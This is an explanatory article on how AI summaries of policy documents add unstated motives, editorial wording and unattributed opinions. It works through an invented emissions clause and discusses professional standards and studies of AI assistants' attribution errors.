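# Keeping interpretation separate from report when AI summarizes policy documents

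## What a policy summary reports and what it adds

A policy document is a text that a public body uses to make, propose or explain a rule, or that someone uses to try to change or challenge one. Examples include bills, statutes, regulations, court filings, official reports, consultation submissions and explanatory statements. Many are hundreds of pages long, and lawyers write a lot of them for other lawyers. A summary condenses the main content into a page or a paragraph for people who will probably never read the original, such as a legislator with a vote that afternoon or a charity deciding whether to respond to a consultation.

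People summarized policy documents professionally long before AI. In the United States, analysts at the Congressional Research Service (CRS), a Library of Congress department that does research for Congress, have written bill summaries since 1935, according to the Library of Congress' *Spring 2023 Program* (2023). The European Union publishes official summaries of its laws on its EUR-Lex portal. Ministries, newspapers, law firms and campaign groups write their own.

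Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do some of this work. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for AI in the German public sector, covers summarization because officials regularly work through policy briefs, legal documents and regulatory reports, and a short "decision-ready" version reduces their workload. One of U.S. Representative Anna Paulina Luna's amendment summaries reached the House Rules Committee with the phrase "Claude responded" still in it, and Luna then said in June 2026 that "most staff" use AI, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026).

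A policy summary can mislead even without the invented facts that people usually worry about, such as a nonexistent section number or a fine that nobody proposed. It can add a motive that the law does not state, or present a minister's hope as a finding. These additions are harder to spot than a made-up penalty because they start from something in the document, so a reader who checks will find a relevant passage.

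### An invented clause and a bad summary of it

The example below is invented. Suppose a law on emissions contains this clause:

> The Agency may require an operator of a covered facility to submit an annual emissions report. An operator with fewer than 50 employees is exempt until 1 January 2029.

The government publishes a statement alongside it:

> The Minister considers that reporting will encourage investment in cleaner equipment.

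An official asks a language model for a one-sentence summary of both and gets this:

> The law cracks down on polluters by forcing all facilities to report emissions each year, which will drive investment in cleaner equipment.

The sentence is fluent and on topic, and "report emissions each year" is a fair paraphrase of "annual emissions report". But the sentence also contains seven mistakes.

| Slip | Words in the summary | Words in the source |
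|---|---|---|
| Motive | "cracks down on" | none; the clause has no stated purpose |
| Value word | "polluters" | "an operator of a covered facility" |
| Legal force | "forcing" | "may require" |
| Scope | "all facilities" | "a covered facility" |
| Omitted exemption | none | "fewer than 50 employees is exempt until 1 January 2029" |
| Certainty about a cause | "will drive" | "considers that reporting will encourage" |
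| Lost speaker | none | "The Minister" |

The verb "crack down" implies a punitive motive because people crack down on misconduct. The clause states no purpose, and the hope in the Minister's statement is about investment. The Minister may also want to punish someone, but nothing in these 40 words shows it.

"Polluters" is an example of editorialization, which means using wording that is not in the source and that implies a point of view or a value judgment. An operator of a covered facility may emit very little, or stay well within the limits of a permit. The annual reports would show how much each operator emits, so calling every operator a polluter is premature.

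"Forcing" changes the legal force of the clause, that is, whether it requires, permits or forbids something. Under "may require", the Agency has a power. Until the Agency uses that power, no operator owes anyone a report, and a plant manager who relied on the summary would start preparing one that nobody had asked for. (The word also carries a whiff of disapproval, so it does some of the same damage as "polluters".)

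"All facilities" and the missing exemption both concern scope, meaning the people, cases, places and times to which a statement applies. The law presumably defines "covered" elsewhere, and replacing the word with "all" removes that limit. The exemption spares operators with fewer than 50 employees until 2029. The owner of a firm with 30 staff would wrongly conclude from the summary that the firm is not exempt.

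The remaining slips are in the second half of the sentence. The Minister believes that reporting will encourage investment, but the summary's "will drive" is a stronger verb and turns that belief into a flat forecast. The summary also doesn't name the Minister. This is attribution loss, which occurs when a claim that the source credits to a person or body appears in the summary as plain fact. The loss matters here because the Minister is promoting the law, and a reader who knew where the forecast came from might well discount it. Newsrooms have attribution rules for much the same reason. The word "which" also joins the Minister's statement to the clause as though both came from the law, when only the clause has legal effect.

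### Added interpretation, fabrication and plain error

Report is the part of a summary that gives the source's content without changing its scope, its certainty or who is speaking. Interpretation is a statement about meaning, motive, cause, importance or merit that goes beyond that content. Interpretation is acceptable in itself, and for many readers it is the most useful part of a briefing. The problem is added interpretation, which a summary presents as if it were report. An analyst who writes "In our view, the clause will mostly affect heavy industry" is interpreting the clause openly. Without "In our view", the same statement would be added interpretation.

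Fabrication and plain error are different from added interpretation. If the summary of the emissions clause had included a €10,000 fine for late reports, that would be fabrication, because the source doesn't mention fines. A plain error misstates something in the source, such as giving an exemption date of 2027 instead of 2029. Both are fairly easy to check, at least in principle, because the checker only has to search the source for the fine or compare the two dates. With added interpretation, the checker finds a relevant passage and then has to compare its strength, reach, tone and speaker with those of the summary.

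Researchers who study AI summaries have a more formal way to draw these lines. They start from faithfulness, the degree to which everything in a summary has support in its source, and they define support through entailment, the relation between a text and a claim that must be true if the text is true. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, write D for the source document, s for a sentence of the summary and E for knowledge about the world outside the document. "D ⊨ s" then means that D entails s. Applied to the emissions clause, their main classes come out like this:

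- Supported: D ⊨ s. "An operator with 30 employees does not have to report in 2028" belongs here. The clause mentions neither that firm nor that year, but the sentence follows from it. Ding and colleagues call this implicit support, and they reserve explicit support for sentences in which every event, relation or state has an equivalent in the source.
- Contradicting: D ⊨ ¬s, where ¬s means "not s". "The exemption ends in 2027" is an example.
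- Out-Dependent: D alone does not entail s, but D and E together do. "The exemption covers most firms in the country" would qualify if business statistics bore it out.
- Fabricated: D entails neither s nor ¬s, and adding E does not yield s either. The €10,000 fine goes here.

They add a label, Ambiguous, for sentences that fall into different classes on different readings.

Added interpretation does not fit into any one of these classes. "Cracks down on polluters" is Fabricated, since neither the clause nor any outside fact establishes a punitive aim. "Will drive investment" might count as Out-Dependent if good evidence on the effects of this reporting rule turned up later. "All facilities" contradicts the exemption, so it is an error as well as an exaggerated reading of the law. The classes describe the logical relation between a sentence and its source, while added interpretation depends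 on how a summary presents a statement. A checker needs both ideas and can use both names for a mistake that fits both.

A sentence can also be too large a unit to label. Ding and colleagues give each sentence one label, or a combined label where readings of it differ, but the invented summary has seven slips in a single sentence. That sentence would be labeled Contradicting because of the exemption, and the label would not record the other six slips. Checking atomic claims helps here. An atomic claim is the smallest statement in a summary that a checker can test separately. "The law applies to all facilities" is one atomic claim, and "the reporting will drive investment" is another.

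Ding and colleagues' counts give some idea of how much of a model's output falls between clear support and clear failure. Two graduate students labelled 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries. The team then used five model judges, which are language models that score another model's output, to flag labels to recheck. In the final labels, 61% of the sentences had explicit support and 13% had implicit support. About 15% were unfaithful, most of them Fabricated, and 9% were Out-Dependent. For GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model in the comparison, 6% of sentences were unfaithful and 16%, more than twice as many, fell into the unsure classes.

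Those documents came from existing collections for summarization and fact-checking research, including stories about golf and athletics, so the percentages can't be assumed to apply to statutes. The models have also changed since then. Still, a checker looking only for clear falsehoods would have missed most of the questionable sentences in GPT-5's summaries.

### How a model goes beyond its source

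Most AI summaries are abstractive, meaning the model writes new sentences instead of copying them from the document. Each new sentence can shift the meaning. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) lists the ways this goes wrong, including unsupported causal links and imported background knowledge as well as fabricated details.

The clearest evidence on plausible additions comes from an older experiment with everyday conversations. In *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024) had GPT-4 and a smaller model, Alpaca-13B, summarize short dialogues. Two linguists marked every part of the summaries that the dialogue didn't support or that distorted it, and a linguist on the research team sorted these errors by type. In one dialogue, Greg and Betsy argue about who can pick up Johnny from kindergarten. GPT-4's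 summary calls Johnny "their son". Neither speaker says how he is related to them, though almost any reader would make the same guess.

Ferracane and colleagues call this circumstantial inference. It made up roughly 38% of the errors in the language models' summaries, against 1% for BART, an older and smaller summarization model. Logical errors fell from over half of all errors in the older models to 17% in the language models. About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained some inconsistency, a lower rate than the older systems had. These figures date from the GPT-4 era and come from summaries of small talk, so the direction of change is more useful than the exact numbers. As crude mistakes became rarer, sensible guesses made up a larger share of the remaining errors.

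Ferracane and colleagues explain the guesses with the philosopher Paul Grice's observation that cooperative speakers leave out what their listeners already know. Greg and Betsy don't need to tell each other whose child Johnny is, so the model guesses. In chat that may be harmless or even helpful. They contrast it with a conversation between doctor and patient, where inferring diabetes from talk about blood sugar would be far more serious.

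Policy documents are more like the doctor's office example. Their drafters also leave things out, but often for reasons unrelated to shared knowledge. A clause may state no purpose because the members who voted for it had different purposes and could agree on the wording only if none was written down. A reader who fills in the most likely motive takes a side in that disagreement, perhaps without noticing. "Cracks down on polluters" probably gets into a summary in a similar way. It is a stock phrase in news coverage of environmental rules, and a model trained on that coverage can readily produce it.

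The user's instruction can make interpretation harder to spot in a summary. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) divides policymaking into separate functions, including interpretation, synthesis and drafting, and describes how models could help with each. For interpretation and synthesis, it specifies output that humans can review. A bare request to "summarize this bill" doesn't separate these functions, so the user gets a polished paragraph that doesn't show where the model interpreted the bill.

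### Two professional rules that draw the line

CRS keeps most interpretation out of its bill summaries by putting it elsewhere. According to the standard that the Library of Congress published on THOMAS, the predecessor of Congress.gov, a CRS analyst writes an abstract when a member introduces a bill. The abstract is about 250 words or fewer and "objectively describes the measure's most significant provisions". Once a committee reports the bill or a chamber passes it, the analyst writes a fuller digest, which also details the bill's effect on programs and current law. Every summary carries the date and the version of the bill, so a reader can tell whether it predates an amendment.

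The governing statute, in title 2 of the U.S. Code, requires CRS to do all its work "without partisan bias" and lists summaries as a separate duty. Another paragraph covers memoranda on the "purpose and effect" of measures due for a hearing, which CRS writes when a committee or member asks. A third covers help for committees that want to estimate a proposal's probable results or decide whether enacting it is advisable. Two of the slips in the emissions summary therefore belong in other CRS products, the motive in a memorandum on purpose and the forecast about investment in an analysis of results.

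Even so, writing the summaries takes judgment. Barbara Perkins, who heads the CRS team that writes them, told the Library of Congress in *A Congress.gov Interview with Barbara Perkins* that analysts "determine what a bill is doing" and then describe the main points in plain English. Describing the effect on current law is harder still. Suppose an earlier statute already required large facilities to report their emissions every two years. A digest of the new clause would have to explain how the two fit together. The analyst would need to find the older statute, read both, and decide whether the new power replaces the old duty or adds to it, because the clause doesn't specify which. By the definitions above, the result is interpretation written as report. CRS readers accept it because trained analysts are responsible for it and anyone can check it against the earlier statute.

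In June 2026, CRS director Karen Donfried listed "nonpartisan" and "objective" first among the service's promises to Congress, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*. Objectivity was also one of the standards in a CRS trial of AI bill summaries, and fewer than 3% of the results met those standards.

Some congressional offices have recombined the duties of summarizing bills and advising on them. In the Committee on House Administration's *Chairman Steil Delivers Opening Remarks at Full Committee Hearing*, the committee's chairman, Bryan Steil, praised a tool built by Representative Keith Self's staff. For less than a dollar per analysis, it summarizes introduced bills, outlines parliamentary considerations, recommends floor strategies and drafts a regulatory impact statement. A member's own staff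 may give partisan advice, but this tool produces the summary and the recommendation in one run, and whether a reader can tell them apart depends on how the office lays out the result.

American intelligence analysts, by contrast, are expected to interpret. Under Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence [ODNI], 2015), they have to address implications for their readers and should not avoid difficult judgments for fear of being wrong. Section D.6.e(3) also requires products to "clearly distinguish" statements of underlying intelligence information from statements of assumptions or judgments. It defines assumptions as "suppositions used to frame or support an argument" and judgments as conclusions based on the underlying information, analysis and assumptions. When an argument depends on an assumption, the analyst should state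 it and explain how the judgment would change if the assumption were wrong.

The directive also assigns probability ranges to words for likelihood, but not to "will". "Likely" means 55 to 80%, "very likely" 80 to 95%, and "almost certain" 95 to 99%.

A briefing on the emissions law in this style would give the clause and the Minister's statement as underlying information. It might then state the assumption that the Agency will use its power widely, and the judgment that some operators will likely invest in cleaner equipment. A reader could disagree with the judgment and still trust the account of the clause. The reader would also know that the analyst puts the chance between 55 and 80%, and that this estimate would no longer hold if the Agency never asks for a report.

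ODNI wrote this for intelligence products, where the underlying information may be doubtful or deliberately false. Policy documents are easier in one respect, because the wording of a clause is fixed and public, so anyone can check it. For someone commissioning AI summaries, the choice between the two rules depends mostly on the reader. A public website that explains bills to everyone has good reason to follow CRS and leave evaluation out. A minister's office usually wants the evaluation, so the labels are the better model there.

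### The objection that every summary interprets

A sceptic can object that report and interpretation can't be separated because every part of a summary involves interpretation. Choosing what to include and how to reword it depends on a view of what the document means and what matters in it. The CRS standard calls for the "most significant" provisions, which the writer has to judge. The prompt for EU legislation in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) forbids the model to introduce legal interpretations absent from the source, but it also asks for the "primary obligations", and identifying those requires interpretation. Even judges "may draw on different philosophies or use different tools" to decide what a law means, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding Federal Legislation*. If judges can disagree about a clause, a paraphrase of it can hardly be neutral.

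Much of this is true, and the sensible response is to grant it and ask which choices the writer was actually forced to make. Some selection is unavoidable in any summary. So is some rewording, if the reader is not a lawyer. But nothing about brevity or plain English required the word "polluters". Compare this version:

> The Agency may require operators of covered facilities to report emissions yearly, with small operators exempt until 2029. The Minister expects this to encourage investment in cleaner equipment.

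The good summary is six words longer than the bad one and has none of the seven slips. Its writer also selected and rephrased, so doing that did not cause the slips.

A writer can therefore test doubtful words by deleting them, or substituting the source's own, and checking whether the reader loses anything the source contains. If not, the words were an addition, and the writer can drop them or label them as interpretation. Someone who thinks the emissions law is a crackdown can still say so in a separate, attributed sentence. Disagreement among judges does little to undermine this test because it mostly concerns contested wording, and no school of statutory interpretation would read an exemption until 2029 as no exemption. Courts also give weight to the distinction between report and interpretation. The Congressional Research Service guide notes that titles and general statements of purpose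 can shed light on a provision but generally do not override its plain language. About three fifths of the sentences in the sample studied by Ding and colleagues matched the source event by event, and a checker can confirm such sentences without any theory of interpretation.

This answer has weaknesses, though, and the worst is that the test misses omissions because it checks only the words that are present. A summary could report the clause's first sentence accurately, leave out the exemption, and mislead the small operators who are exempt. The better version above has a milder form of this fault because it replaces the clause's threshold of 50 employees with "small operators." Whether this matters depends on the reader, but an operator with 45 employees would want the number.

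Statements about a bill's effect on current law depend on knowledge from outside the document, so a strict checker would remove them, but a digest without them is of little use to a legislator. Labeling "this replaces the two-yearly reporting duty" as the analyst's opinion would suggest more doubt than exists if the older statute is clear. It probably makes more sense to cite the older statute, so that a reader can check the comparison, than to argue over whether the sentence is report or interpretation.

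In *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?*, Jing (2026) imagines a historical report in which every citation is genuine and every factual check succeeds, but the central causal judgment merely repeats another scholar's view without testing it against the primary material. The interpretation is not established, even though no single sentence is at fault. The paper is conceptual, concerns the humanities and contains no measurements, but the same problem could arise in a policy summary that attributes each claim correctly and still implies, through the order of its sentences, that one provision caused another. Jing asks that readers be able to tell facts from inferences. Labeling an inference makes that possible but gives readers no reason to think the inference is sound.

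Finally, the source itself may be unclear. "An operator with fewer than 50 employees" could mean 50 at the facility or 50 across the whole company, and the clause does not specify when to count them. A paraphrase such as "small companies" implies the company-wide count and hides the ambiguity from the reader. Fewer than 1% of the sentences that Ding and colleagues labelled were ambiguous, but the rate for statutes is likely to be higher, because a second reading can be worth a lot of money. Where a phrase has two plausible meanings, the summary should keep the phrase. Writing "operators with fewer than 50 employees" instead of "small operators" adds four words, but it leaves the question open for whoever has the authority to decide it.

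## Keeping opinions attached to the people who hold them

The bad summary of the emissions clause presented a Minister's hope as a forecast and didn't say whose it was. This mistake is easy to make with policy documents because they contain so many people's views. A consultation report may include the views of two hundred respondents, and a judgment usually sets out each side's argument before the court rules on it. If a summary leaves out who said what, readers can't tell a lobbyist's prediction from a finding.

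Journalists have worked on this problem for much longer than AI developers, so their rules are a good starting point for anyone who writes or checks policy summaries.

### When a newsroom requires a name

In *When is it OK to use anonymous sources*, the Associated Press, an American news agency, requires its reporters to attribute "any disputable facts" that the agency did not witness, gather or confirm for itself. If someone told the reporter something, the story should name that person just before or after the information first appears.

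The rule therefore applies when a fact is disputable and the reporter has it second-hand. Someone summarizing a policy document almost always has the facts second-hand, because the document is their only source. Their main task is to decide which statements are disputable.

AP is stricter about opinions than about facts when a source is anonymous. In 2009 it allowed material from an anonymous source only if it was "information and not opinion or speculation", was vital to the story and was unavailable on other terms. AP (2024) kept the bar on anonymous opinion. AP probably makes this distinction because other reporters can often confirm an anonymous fact, whereas the weight of an opinion depends heavily on who holds it. Readers would weigh "The ban will fail" differently if it came from the official who has to enforce the ban than if it came from the company suing to stop it.

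Reuters, another large news agency, treats attribution as part of accuracy. The accuracy chapter of its handbook (Reuters, 2012) has sections on sourcing, quotes and attribution, and it ranks a Reuters journalist or camera as the best source on an event Reuters witnessed. Reuters' *Standards & Values* also lists "Avoid injecting unattributed opinion in a news story" among the ten hallmarks of the agency's journalism.

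The word "unattributed" is important there, because a news story can be full of opinions as long as each is attributed to someone. The reporter's own opinion doesn't belong in the story, and newspapers usually print it separately, under a label such as "analysis" or "comment". The Congressional Research Service and American intelligence agencies separate report from interpretation in much the same way, by using different products or labels.

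European public broadcasters describe their practice similarly in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study that the European Broadcasting Union ran with the BBC. They say that their news mixes fact and opinion, and that they signpost the opinions clearly and generally attribute them to specific people or organizations.

Some newsrooms apply these rules more strictly than others. *Attribution and Sourcing* (2003), from the American journalism institute Poynter, sets out a range of positions. At the strict end, reporters attribute everything to a named source unless they saw it themselves or it is established knowledge. Toward the relaxed end, some complain that too much attribution clutters a story and that reporters should verify things instead. The complaint is reasonable, and it applies to summaries too. A paragraph with "according to" in every sentence is tiring to read, and attributing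 an undisputed fact can make it look doubtful. But nobody can check whether a tax is "unfair" or confirm this year what a rule will do by 2030, so those statements still need attribution.

### Why "is seen as" is not attribution

The sentence "The reporting rule is seen as a burden on small firms" uses the passive voice to leave out who holds that view. The reader can't tell whether it comes from one trade association, most of the affected firms, or the model's general impression of how people talk about regulation. The sentence still looks careful because it reports the view without endorsing it.

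"Is seen as a burden" can do more damage than "the rule is a burden" because it implies that many people agree. A reader might question the bare assertion, which looks like an opinion, but "is seen as" looks like a report of what people think, which would need a survey or at least a count to support it. "Is considered", "critics argue", "many believe" and "concerns remain" have the same fault to different degrees, though "critics argue" at least identifies which side holds the view, without naming anyone.

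Vague attribution is sometimes accurate. If a consultation report includes the sentence "some respondents felt the rule was a burden" and names nobody, the summary should also use "some respondents". Santa Clara University's *Teaching media sourcing literacy through annotations* (2025), a guide to marking up the sources in news stories, includes the category "Unnamed Group of People" alongside named persons, named organizations, anonymous sources and documents. A checker can use these categories to compare a summary with its source and find lost information, such as a named organization that has become an unnamed group.

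### Who is speaking in a policy document

Newsroom rules on attribution need one adjustment for law. A reporter covering a factory fire needs a source for its cause, but a person summarizing a statute doesn't need one for "operators with fewer than 50 employees are exempt until 2029", because the clause itself creates the exemption. Other passages in the same documents are claims, and the reader needs to know who is making them.

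| Document | Passages that can stand alone | Passages that need a speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Duties, powers, exemptions, dates | Findings of fact in the opening sections (the legislature) |
| Explanatory statement | Which clause does what, where the text bears it out | Expected benefits and costs (the minister or department) |
| Judgment | The order the court made | Arguments (the party), reasons (the court), dissents (the judge) |
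| Consultation report | The dates and the number of responses | Views (the respondent), replies (the public body) |
| Court filing | The relief that the party asks for | Nearly everything else (the party that filed it) |

Court judgments and consultation reports are probably the hardest to summarize because the speaker can change from one paragraph to the next. A judge may spend three pages setting out an argument and then reject it in one line. If a model takes a sentence from those three pages and adds "the court explained that", it attributes the losing side's argument to the court. Searching the document for the sentence won't reveal this serious error, because the words do appear there.

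Some claims pass through several sources, as when a minister cites a department's estimate that used a trade association's figure. In an example from the EBU study, Radio France asked Google's assistant Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Gemini repeated a claim about Musk's appeal to extremist communities and credited it to a Wikipedia page. That page credited "some media outlets" and referred to a paywalled article in *Le Monde*. Gemini's answer therefore named a website but not the person who had made the judgment. In a policy summary, it is usually enough to name who made the claim and who is relying on it, as in "the Minister, citing the trade association's survey, said".

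### Three AI tools and 300 documents about TikTok

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, ran the most relevant test of attribution loss, because many of their documents were legal or governmental. They collected 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers about the campaign to ban TikTok in the United States. They then gave three AI tools five queries like those a reporter covering the story might use.

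The broadest query was "What are the most dominant arguments for banning TikTok in the United States?" The next was for a summary of the discussion in the five most comprehensive documents, and the third was for the national-security arguments in the court cases. The fourth was for a comparison of the Supreme Court's decision in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* with a *Washington Post* article about the case. The last was for a point-by-point list of the arguments in the decision, with testimony, data and page numbers.

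Hagar and colleagues ran the queries on random samples of 10 and 100 documents and on the full 300. Every sample included the two documents that the comparison query named. The tools, which they tested in July and August 2025, handled the documents differently:

- ChatGPT, running GPT-5, used retrieval, meaning that the software first searches the documents for relevant passages and the model then answers from those. Its limit was 100 documents.
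- NotebookLM, a Google product for questions about uploaded documents, also used retrieval and attached citations to its answers.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro received all the documents in the prompt, about 923,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for the full set.

One of the three researchers read all the answers sentence by sentence, marked the hallucinations (plausible statements that the documents don't support), and graded each as mild, moderate or alarming.

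Of the 40 answers, 12 (30%) contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% (2 of 15) for NotebookLM. Faulty answers averaged four hallucinations each for Gemini, three for NotebookLM and 1.5 for ChatGPT. Half of the hallucinations were moderate, and five (14%) were alarming, including an invented motive for the ban.

The researchers had planned to sort the errors with an existing scheme that has categories such as wrong numbers and dates. Almost all of the errors ended up under "miscellaneous". The tools had made up several quotations and expanded one acronym wrongly, but they had mostly got names and figures right. So the team reviewed the miscellaneous errors again and found two main patterns.

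The first was attribution loss, which Hagar and colleagues also call attribution drift. The tool presented a senator's opinion from a hearing as an uncontested statement about TikTok's dangers. It also turned worries that a news article had quoted from a source into its own assertions. Sometimes it hedged with "is seen as" without saying who held the view. A reporter who reads such an answer can't judge whether the speaker is trustworthy, because the answer doesn't identify the speaker.

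In the other pattern, the tools described the documents themselves in ways the text didn't support, calling an article "written for a general audience" and a filing "intended for legal practitioners". Some of these descriptions may be right, since most court filings are for lawyers, but in policy work they can still mislead. If a summary describes a regulator's guidance as "aimed at large operators", a small operator may stop reading, even though the guidance applies to everyone. A label such as "a technical document for specialists" also discourages readers from opening the original, which is the only place they can catch the summary's other mistakes.

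Both patterns appeared with retrieval and with whole documents in the prompt. Hagar and colleagues conclude that the usual advice to verify everything needs refining. They think names and facts are likely to be right, so it is more useful to check interpretation, characterization and attribution. They suggest asking whether the document makes an argument or only mentions the topic, and exactly who made the claim.

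### How far to trust the TikTok numbers

The study is good evidence that these errors occur but weak evidence of how often. Hagar and colleagues call their findings directional and note that they covered one topic with one mix of documents. One person did all the marking, so the study doesn't measure how often a second reader would have agreed, and reasonable people could differ over whether "is seen as" is a hallucination or just poor writing.

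The paper is also inconsistent about how many answers ChatGPT and Gemini gave. According to the methods section, ChatGPT gave 10, since it couldn't take the 300-document set, and the other tools gave 15 each. The results section lists 10 answers for Gemini (4 faulty) and 15 for ChatGPT (6 faulty). The methods section is probably right. Multiplying each tool's faulty answers by its average number of hallucinations gives a total of 36 hallucinations if ChatGPT gave 10 answers, and 31 if Gemini did. The five alarming hallucinations are 14% of 36, which matches the paper, but 16% of 31. Either way, ChatGPT and Gemini each have a 40% rate of faulty answers, so the main result doesn't change.

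The difference between the tools is less certain. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives the probability of a gap at least this large if two tools really had the same error rate. For 2 of 15 against 6 of 15, that probability is about 0.21, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Pooling ChatGPT and Gemini gives 2 of 15 against 10 of 25 and a probability of about 0.15. Even these figures overstate the evidence for a difference, because each tool got the same five queries again with a different number of documents, so the answers weren't independent.

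Hagar and colleagues advise newsrooms that the choice of tool matters more than the wording of the prompt, but their data can't support that. They varied how specific the queries were but never tried an instruction such as "name the speaker for every opinion", so we can't tell from this study how much it would have helped.

Their preference for tools that cite passages is sensible for other reasons, since a citation makes the original faster to find. But several people may speak in the cited passage. A link to page 40 of a hearing transcript doesn't show which senator on that page expressed a view. NotebookLM cites its sources and still made errors of this kind.

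### What 22 broadcasters found

The EBU and BBC study is far larger, though its task was less like summarizing a policy document. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of the AI assistants ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions, in 14 languages. The questions came from audience searches and ranged from "Who is the Pope?" to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" Each prompt began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible.

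271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written each one. They rated accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorialization, choosing between no issues, some issues, significant issues and "don't know". An issue counted as significant if it would have a material effect, for example by misleading a reader.

Two of the rating questions directly concerned attribution. One was "Is the response clear about what is someone's opinion and what is fact?" The other was whether answers that used the broadcaster's news added editorializing or attributed opinions to the broadcaster.

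| Result | Opinion presented as fact | Editorialization |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in the count | 2,709 | 2,221 |
| Significant issues | 176 (6%) | 141 (6%) |
| Some issues | 474 (17%) | 305 (14%) |
| Range of significant issues across broadcasters | 1% to 17% | 2% to 15% |

The rate of significant issues was 6% both for blurring opinion with fact and for editorialization. Including milder cases, nearly a quarter of the answers blurred opinion and fact, and a fifth of those using a broadcaster's material contained editorialization. The assistants had similar rates for blurring opinion and fact, at 6 to 8%. Gemini was worst on editorialization, with significant issues in 11% of its answers.

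In 107 of the 176 significant cases of opinion presented as fact, the journalists recorded that the problem involved their own organization's news. These broadcasters generally attribute opinions in their stories, so in many of those cases the story probably named the person whose opinion the assistant presented as fact.

The wide range across broadcasters partly reflects small samples. Each set of ratings covered only about 120 answers, so 1% is about one answer. The EBU acknowledges that some of the spread also comes from journalists applying the scale differently. Project teams later checked the significant issues to make sure each was well evidenced and correctly classified. That check is better at removing false alarms than at finding problems a journalist missed, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

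### The tariff answers

When Radio-Canada asked Copilot "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", Copilot answered that the United States was imposing tariffs "equivalent to those applied by its trading partners" and was taking subsidies, taxes and regulations into account. Copilot presented this as fact, but it was the White House's explanation. According to the journalist who rated the answer, several economists had refuted it.

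Other assistants' answers leaned the opposite way. In an answer to the German broadcaster ZDF, Perplexity wrote that Trump had used "his own, politically motivated formula", but neither of the two ZDF stories it cited described it that way. In an answer to the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, ChatGPT wrote that Trump had often used "simplistic, even flawed" methods and cited RTBF, which had used neither word. ChatGPT's answer to Radio France ended with a summary sentence that mentioned "exaggerated figures" and "a controversial calculation method". That sentence had no citation, but nearly all the rest of the answer drew on Radio France, so a listener might well have taken it for the station's own judgment.

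Copilot's answer favored the government and the others favored its critics, so checking for attribution loss only in summaries that lean one way would miss some cases. A checker who dislikes a policy will probably notice the minister's unattributed promise but overlook the word "flawed".

The repairs differ too. Copilot's sentence would be accurate with "the White House says" added. Adding a name to "politically motivated" wouldn't help, because nobody in the cited stories had used the phrase. If an economist elsewhere did call the formula politically motivated, the answer should name and cite that economist; otherwise, it should leave the phrase out.

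### Names that are present but wrong

The companion guide, the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), separates three kinds of error that the journalists found: opinions not marked as opinions; opinions with a wrong, vague or missing attribution; and editorialization in the assistant's own voice. One answer can contain all three. The second kind matters to a checker because the sentence can name someone and so look properly attributed.

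When the assistants misattributed an opinion, they often credited whoever had published it. Gemini wrote that "critics, including SVT" argued that Orbán's reforms had undermined democratic institutions, but SVT, the Swedish public broadcaster, had only reported on critics. Copilot credited ZDF with an analysis showing that climate change had raised the risk of forest fires around Los Angeles, when the claim came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. The same mistake is easy to make with policy documents. If one witness quoted in a committee's report says that a scheme is failing, "The committee's report states that the scheme is failing" may be literally true, but a reader would take it for the committee's conclusion.

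An AI summary can also attribute an opinion to someone more senior than the person who expressed it. ChatGPT attributed to President Zelensky the view that Ukraine's minerals deal was "balanced and fair", though the source had correctly quoted Yulia Svyrydenko, then the economic affairs minister. A policy summary that replaces "a junior minister" with "the government" makes the same change, and may present a personal remark as official policy.

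A summary can attribute an opinion to the right person but give a useless description of them. Perplexity quoted "a commentator" on Zelensky's clothes without mentioning that the person was a cousin of U.S. Vice President JD Vance. Similarly, "an industry expert" is a poor description of someone who works for a company that the bill would regulate.

### How the news results carry over

The assistants in the EBU study answered news questions and had to find their own sources on the web. A model that is given a bill to summarize doesn't have to search, which avoids errors that come from picking an old article or a satirical column. Attribution might therefore be better in a policy summary than in the study.

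Other differences suggest that AI summaries of policy documents would do worse. Several of the 30 questions left almost no room for opinion, such as how many countries will host the 2026 World Cup. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of the answers to that question had a significant issue of some kind, compared with 40% for the question about Orbán and 46% for the one about tariffs. A consultation report consists largely of opinions, so it is more like the Orbán question. The 6% is also a share of whole answers, and a ten-page summary has many more places than a short chatbot reply where it could fail to say who holds an opinion.

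The assistants also seem to have been improving. The BBC ran a similar test alone on answers from December 2024, and the EBU compares the BBC's results from both rounds. The share of answers with significant opinion-as-fact problems fell from 12% to 3% in about six months, and editorialization fell too. The drop is large enough to take seriously, even though the samples were modest (362 and 237 answers), the methods differed slightly, and the second round had fewer questions about fast-moving stories.

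Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies, and no rerun with the newer models appears to have been published by December 2026. When the study appeared, the EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis (EBU, 2025). But Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), which covered an EBU event in July 2026, still used the October 2025 figures.

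Recent tests of chatbots have mostly measured things other than whether they attribute opinions to the people who hold them. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, describes a trial in which the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, wrote queries around false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically, although the AI summaries above search results did worse. This is encouraging, but a model can recognize propaganda and still drop a senator's name from an opinion. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* audited six chatbots on questions from BBC news and found that they relied heavily on English-language sites, even for news in other languages. That finding is about which outlets chatbots cite,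 and an answer can cite the right outlet without saying whose opinion it is reporting.

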